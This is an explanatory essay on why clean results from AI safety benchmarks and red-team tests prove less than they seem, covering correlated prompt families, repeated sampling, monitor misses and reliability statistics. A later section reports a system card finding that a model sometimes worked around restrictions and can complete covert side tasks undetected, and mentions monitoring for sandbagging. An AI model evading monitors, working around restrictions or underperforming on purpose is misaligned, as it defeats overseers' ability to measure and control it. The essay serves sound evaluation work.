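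The example has 520 prompts because that is the size of AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that contains many near-duplicates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the same 0.57% and cautions that related prompts would weaken the result. Bandana Kaur, who wrote the paper, works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may have a commercial interest in how developers test their models. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the paper both defends and criticizes safety benchmarks.

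### When each family has its own failure rate

To allow for families, Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model described earlier, which draws each family's failure rate from a beta distribution, here with mean $p$. With $\theta=(1-\rho)/\rho$, the chance that a family of $m$ prompts produces no failure is

$$P(\text{family clean})=\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{p\,\theta}{\theta+j}\right)$$

Each factor is the chance of passing one more prompt after passing $j$ others. Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, the true failure rate is 1%, and ρ is 0.3. The first prompt in a family has a 1% chance of failure. If the model passes it, the family probably has a below-average failure rate, so the second prompt has only a 0.7% chance of failure. After nine passes, the tenth has a 0.2% chance. Multiplying the ten factors gives a 95.8% chance of passing a whole family, and so about a 10% chance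 of passing all 520 prompts. If the prompts were independent, that chance would be only 0.5%.

The model would fail 5.2 prompts on average whether its failures were independent or correlated (ρ = 0.3). Independent failures would fall in about five families, while correlated failures would fall in about two, with two or three in each, so a test would be more likely to miss them all.

A shortcut is to divide 520 by the design effect of 3.7 and use the effective sample size, 141, in the formula for independent prompts. This gives a 24% chance of a clean result instead of 10%. The table compares the two methods for other values of ρ.

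| ρ | Chance of a clean result at a 1% failure rate | Same, by the shortcut | Upper bound after a clean result | Same, by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 24% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.74 | 38% | 51% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic here because the design effect describes the variance of the average, while the chance of a clean result depends on the whole distribution of family failure rates, and in particular on how many families have a low but nonzero rate.

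The beta distribution is an assumption. If instead about 3% of families have a failure rate of 31% and the rest never fail, the overall failure rate is still 1% and ρ is still 0.3. But the chance of a clean result is 19%, and the upper bound after a clean result is 1.8%, compared with 1.3% under the beta distribution. We can't tell from a clean test's scores which distribution is more accurate.

Only the bound in the last row of the table avoids this assumption. A family can't be clean unless its first prompt is, so its chance of being clean is at most $1-p$, however its prompts depend on one another. If $k$ independent families of equal size are all clean, the failure rate is at most $1-0.05^{1/k}$ with 95% confidence. For 52 families this is 5.6%, the same as for 52 single prompts. This bound is cautious, but an evaluator can calculate it without knowing ρ.

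### Where ρ can come from

A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, because the results are all zeros whether the prompts in a family always pass or fail together or have nothing in common. An evaluator who wants a bound between the extremes of 0.57% and 5.6% has to take ρ from another test.

One source for ρ is an earlier model's results on the same prompts, if that model failed often enough. Another is the same model's results under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals. Versions trained without safeguards are less useful if they comply with almost every request, because scores that are almost all failures have almost no variance either. A borrowed ρ may not suit a model that fails much less often. A test with no failures can't be used to check the borrowed value, so it makes sense to report the bound for several values of ρ.

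When a count is zero, even careful studies sometimes use a formula that omits ρ. *Who Gets Named*, the study of when models name individual people, widened the intervals for its comparisons between prompts to allow for correlated answers. But for zero counts it reports bounds from the standard exact method, Clopper-Pearson, which assumes independent trials.

Defining the families before running the test helps more than any formula. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that develop broadly harmful behaviour, treats a prompt, all its paraphrases and every answer to them as one cluster. In one of its test sets, 195 prompt identifiers correspond to 75 distinct prompts. Finding no failures on 195 independent prompts would put an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, but if the prompts form 75 clusters that each pass or fail as a whole, the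 bound would be 3.9%. The paper reports that counting every row as independent would inflate the effective sample more than a hundredfold for one measurement.

Human red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, create a different kind of item family, because an expert may send a hundred messages and choose each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial because the messages depend on one another and are not alike. A second trial would need a fresh start with a different operator or random seed.

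### Clean after five answers

A model can refuse a request five times and comply on the sixth. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) measured how often this happens using 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model responded to every prompt five times in one run and 150 times in another.

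| | One model | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with none in 5 answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts with a failure in 150 answers | 790 (16%) | 214 (4%) |

If a model answers a prompt five times without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that prompt is still 45%. A model that fails on a prompt one time in 20 will give five answers without a failure 77% of the time. The longer run also missed some failures. By subtraction, seven prompts for the first model and eight for the second produced at least one failure in five answers but none in the later 150.

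*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also found failures on fixed prompts, including in about 5.5% of Gemma's answers at temperature zero. It reports that the estimated failure probability starts near zero with few samples and rises before it settles, and concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. Shallow testing does underestimate the share of prompts on which a model *ever* fails, since that share can only grow with more attempts. But one answer to each prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate per answer. If the early estimates of that rate were low, luck or a change in the mix of prompts must be part of the reason.

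An evaluator therefore has to choose between finding the weak prompts and estimating how often the model fails on requests in general. Finding weak prompts takes many answers to each prompt, while estimating the general failure rate mainly takes more unrelated prompts. The unit of the published count also depends on which goal the evaluator chooses.

Kaur's main example of this problem is the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic published in 2023. On Kaur's reading, the card reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on exactly four of 328 held-out prompts. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, so the judges scored 1,640 responses, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. The share of harmful responses is the rate that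 matters for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

Kaur considers that rate unrecoverable, but the counts limit its possible range. If the count included every prompt with at least one harmful response out of five, between four and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts. This describes correlation within a family but doesn't quantify it.

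### One or two failures

If one of the 520 prompts fails, the standard error is positive but barely more useful than it is with no failures. The naive and clustered standard errors are almost the same, at 0.19 points, because one failure gives no evidence about whether failures come in groups. A bootstrap that resamples the 52 families leaves out the family with the failure 36% of the time and rarely includes it more than three times, so its 95% interval runs from 0% to about 0.6%. The exact interval for independent prompts extends to about 1.1%, so the bootstrap interval is much too short even if the prompts are independent.

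When a test finds several failures, it matters how they are spread across families. Four failures give a standard error of about 0.4 points if each is in a different family and about 0.8 points if all are in the same one. Failures concentrated in one family also suggest a specific weakness that the developer can investigate.

Comparisons between two models have the same weakness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant uses an exact paired McNemar test to mark statistically significant changes. This test ignores the prompts on which both models get the same result and checks whether the remaining disagreements are split too unevenly to be chance. If the new model fails nine prompts that the old one passed, and the old model fails one that the new one passed, the p-value is 0.02. The calculation treats the ten disagreements as independent. If the nine prompts are paraphrases of one request,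 and the models always differ the same way on them, there are only two independent disagreements, one in each direction, and no evidence of a change.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages affect the safety of AI agents, avoids this problem with a test that flips the sign of the difference for whole pairs of tasks, so results from the same pair stay together. One group of comparisons had only 12 pairs. The paper warns that even clustered intervals deserve caution with so few, and it also recalculates the results with each pair left out in turn. In general, if a model had no failures on 12 independent clusters, the bound that needs no ρ would be 22%, however many runs each cluster contained.

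### What model and system cards report

Developers rarely publish enough information for a reader to make these corrections. In a preliminary check, Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI companies, dating from 2023 to May 2025. Only one reported harm rate came with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents described the dependence between trials.

Cards have become longer since then, and the test in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant card improves on bare percentages, but it still assumes independent prompts. The rates in xAI's table have no intervals. Many of the benchmarks that developers use also lack reported uncertainty. Jin and colleagues' comparison of evaluation suites lists it as not reported for HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and R-Judge, which test how models handle harmful or risky situations, and for WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. Recent research papers, such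 as *SwarmSafe-Delta*, do include intervals computed by resampling whole clusters.

Kaur proposes that developers publish a few more numbers for each category of harm, including the number of trials and what counts as one, the number of answers per prompt, the exact number of failures, and an estimate of ρ or an upper limit for it. Developers already have the data for most of these, but they can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures.

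The question of what counts as a trial also arises in reports on a model's real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It also reports that monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. Completions from the same task or user are related, so counting each one as a separate trial overstates the amount of evidence, as counting each variant does in a template benchmark.

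Missed detections matter at least as much. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each failure, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of completions can reveal that kind, because every trial shares the same error, like the bias of a single judge. Anthropic's card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and describes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

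### A long run without failures

Engineers who test safety-critical software have faced the same problem for longer. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a protection system with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If tests are independent, engineers need about 46,000 of them without a failure to be 99% confident that a system meets this target. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated what happens if an assessor isn't sure that the tests are independent.

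They use a chain of tests in which each result can depend on the one before. If $x$ is the failure rate and $\lambda$ is the chance that a failure follows a failure, the probability of $n$ tests without failure is

$$L=(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $\lambda=x$, the tests are independent and $L=(1-x)^n$. When $\lambda=1$, $L$ is $1-x$ for every $n$, because the tests either all pass or all fail. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then be as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one.

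Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated, and work out the least confidence consistent with this doubt. At first, clean tests raise this minimum confidence about as much as they would if independence were certain. With more clean tests, it levels off and eventually falls towards zero.

More clean tests can reduce confidence in a system, as a simplified example shows. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the system is good and a 5% chance that it is bad. A good system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each test, independently of the others. A bad one has a 99% chance of passing every test in a series and a 1% chance of failing every one. After 100,000 clean tests, the chance that the system is good drops from 95% to 88%, and after a million it is below 0.1%. A good system would almost certainly have failed at least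 once in a million tests, while a bad one would still have a 99% chance of passing them all. A suspiciously long clean run is therefore evidence that something is wrong with the tests. They may be too easy, for instance, or the scoring may miss failures.

The fall towards zero depends on two strong assumptions, that the assessor's doubt is distributed in the most damaging way and that the software has at least one fault. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing for fault-free software brings the cautious answer much closer to the usual one. A language model that anyone can prompt in any way is unlikely to be fault-free, but allowing for a failure rate far below the one tested would have a similar effect for any realistic number of prompts.

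In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a run with some failures can justify more confidence than a run with none. Isolated failures among many successes are evidence that the tests don't all pass or fail together and that the scoring can detect a failure. In general, though, each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed to support a given claim. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which assuming independence does little harm.

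Even if a new model never fails a safety test, evaluators can get some assurance that the test can detect failures. Kaur suggests running the same test on a reference model that they know can produce the harmful output. If the test finds no failures there either, a clean result for the new model is very little evidence that the model is safe.

### Clean results and common failures

Kaur rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a model fails 1% of the time, 299 independent prompts are enough to reveal at least one failure with 95% probability, and AdvBench has more prompts than that. A clean result can also help distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, because on 520 independent prompts it is 13.7 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur points out that such a result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure.

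Dependence between prompts weakens this defence but doesn't refute it. Under the beta-binomial model, with families of ten prompts and ρ = 0.3, a test needs 70 families, or 700 prompts, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure when the true failure rate is 1%. If a test of 52 families finds no failures, the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of 3.1, compared with 13.7 if the prompts were independent. The factor is only 1.3 if each family passes or fails as a whole. A developer could still use such a test to rule out a failure rate of 10%, since even the most cautious upper bound is 5.6%.

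The test would be too small to detect rare failures reliably even if all its prompts were independent. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of showing no failures on 520 independent prompts, and a model that fails on one in 10,000 would have a 95% chance. Finding at least one failure from the second model with 95% probability would take about 30,000 independent prompts, or roughly 69,000 prompts in families of ten with ρ = 0.3. Kaur argues that below some failure rate, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence.

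All these bounds apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, and real attacks might look more like the benchmarks. But without reason to think that the test requests represent real ones, a test with no failures gives no upper bound on how often the model fails in use.
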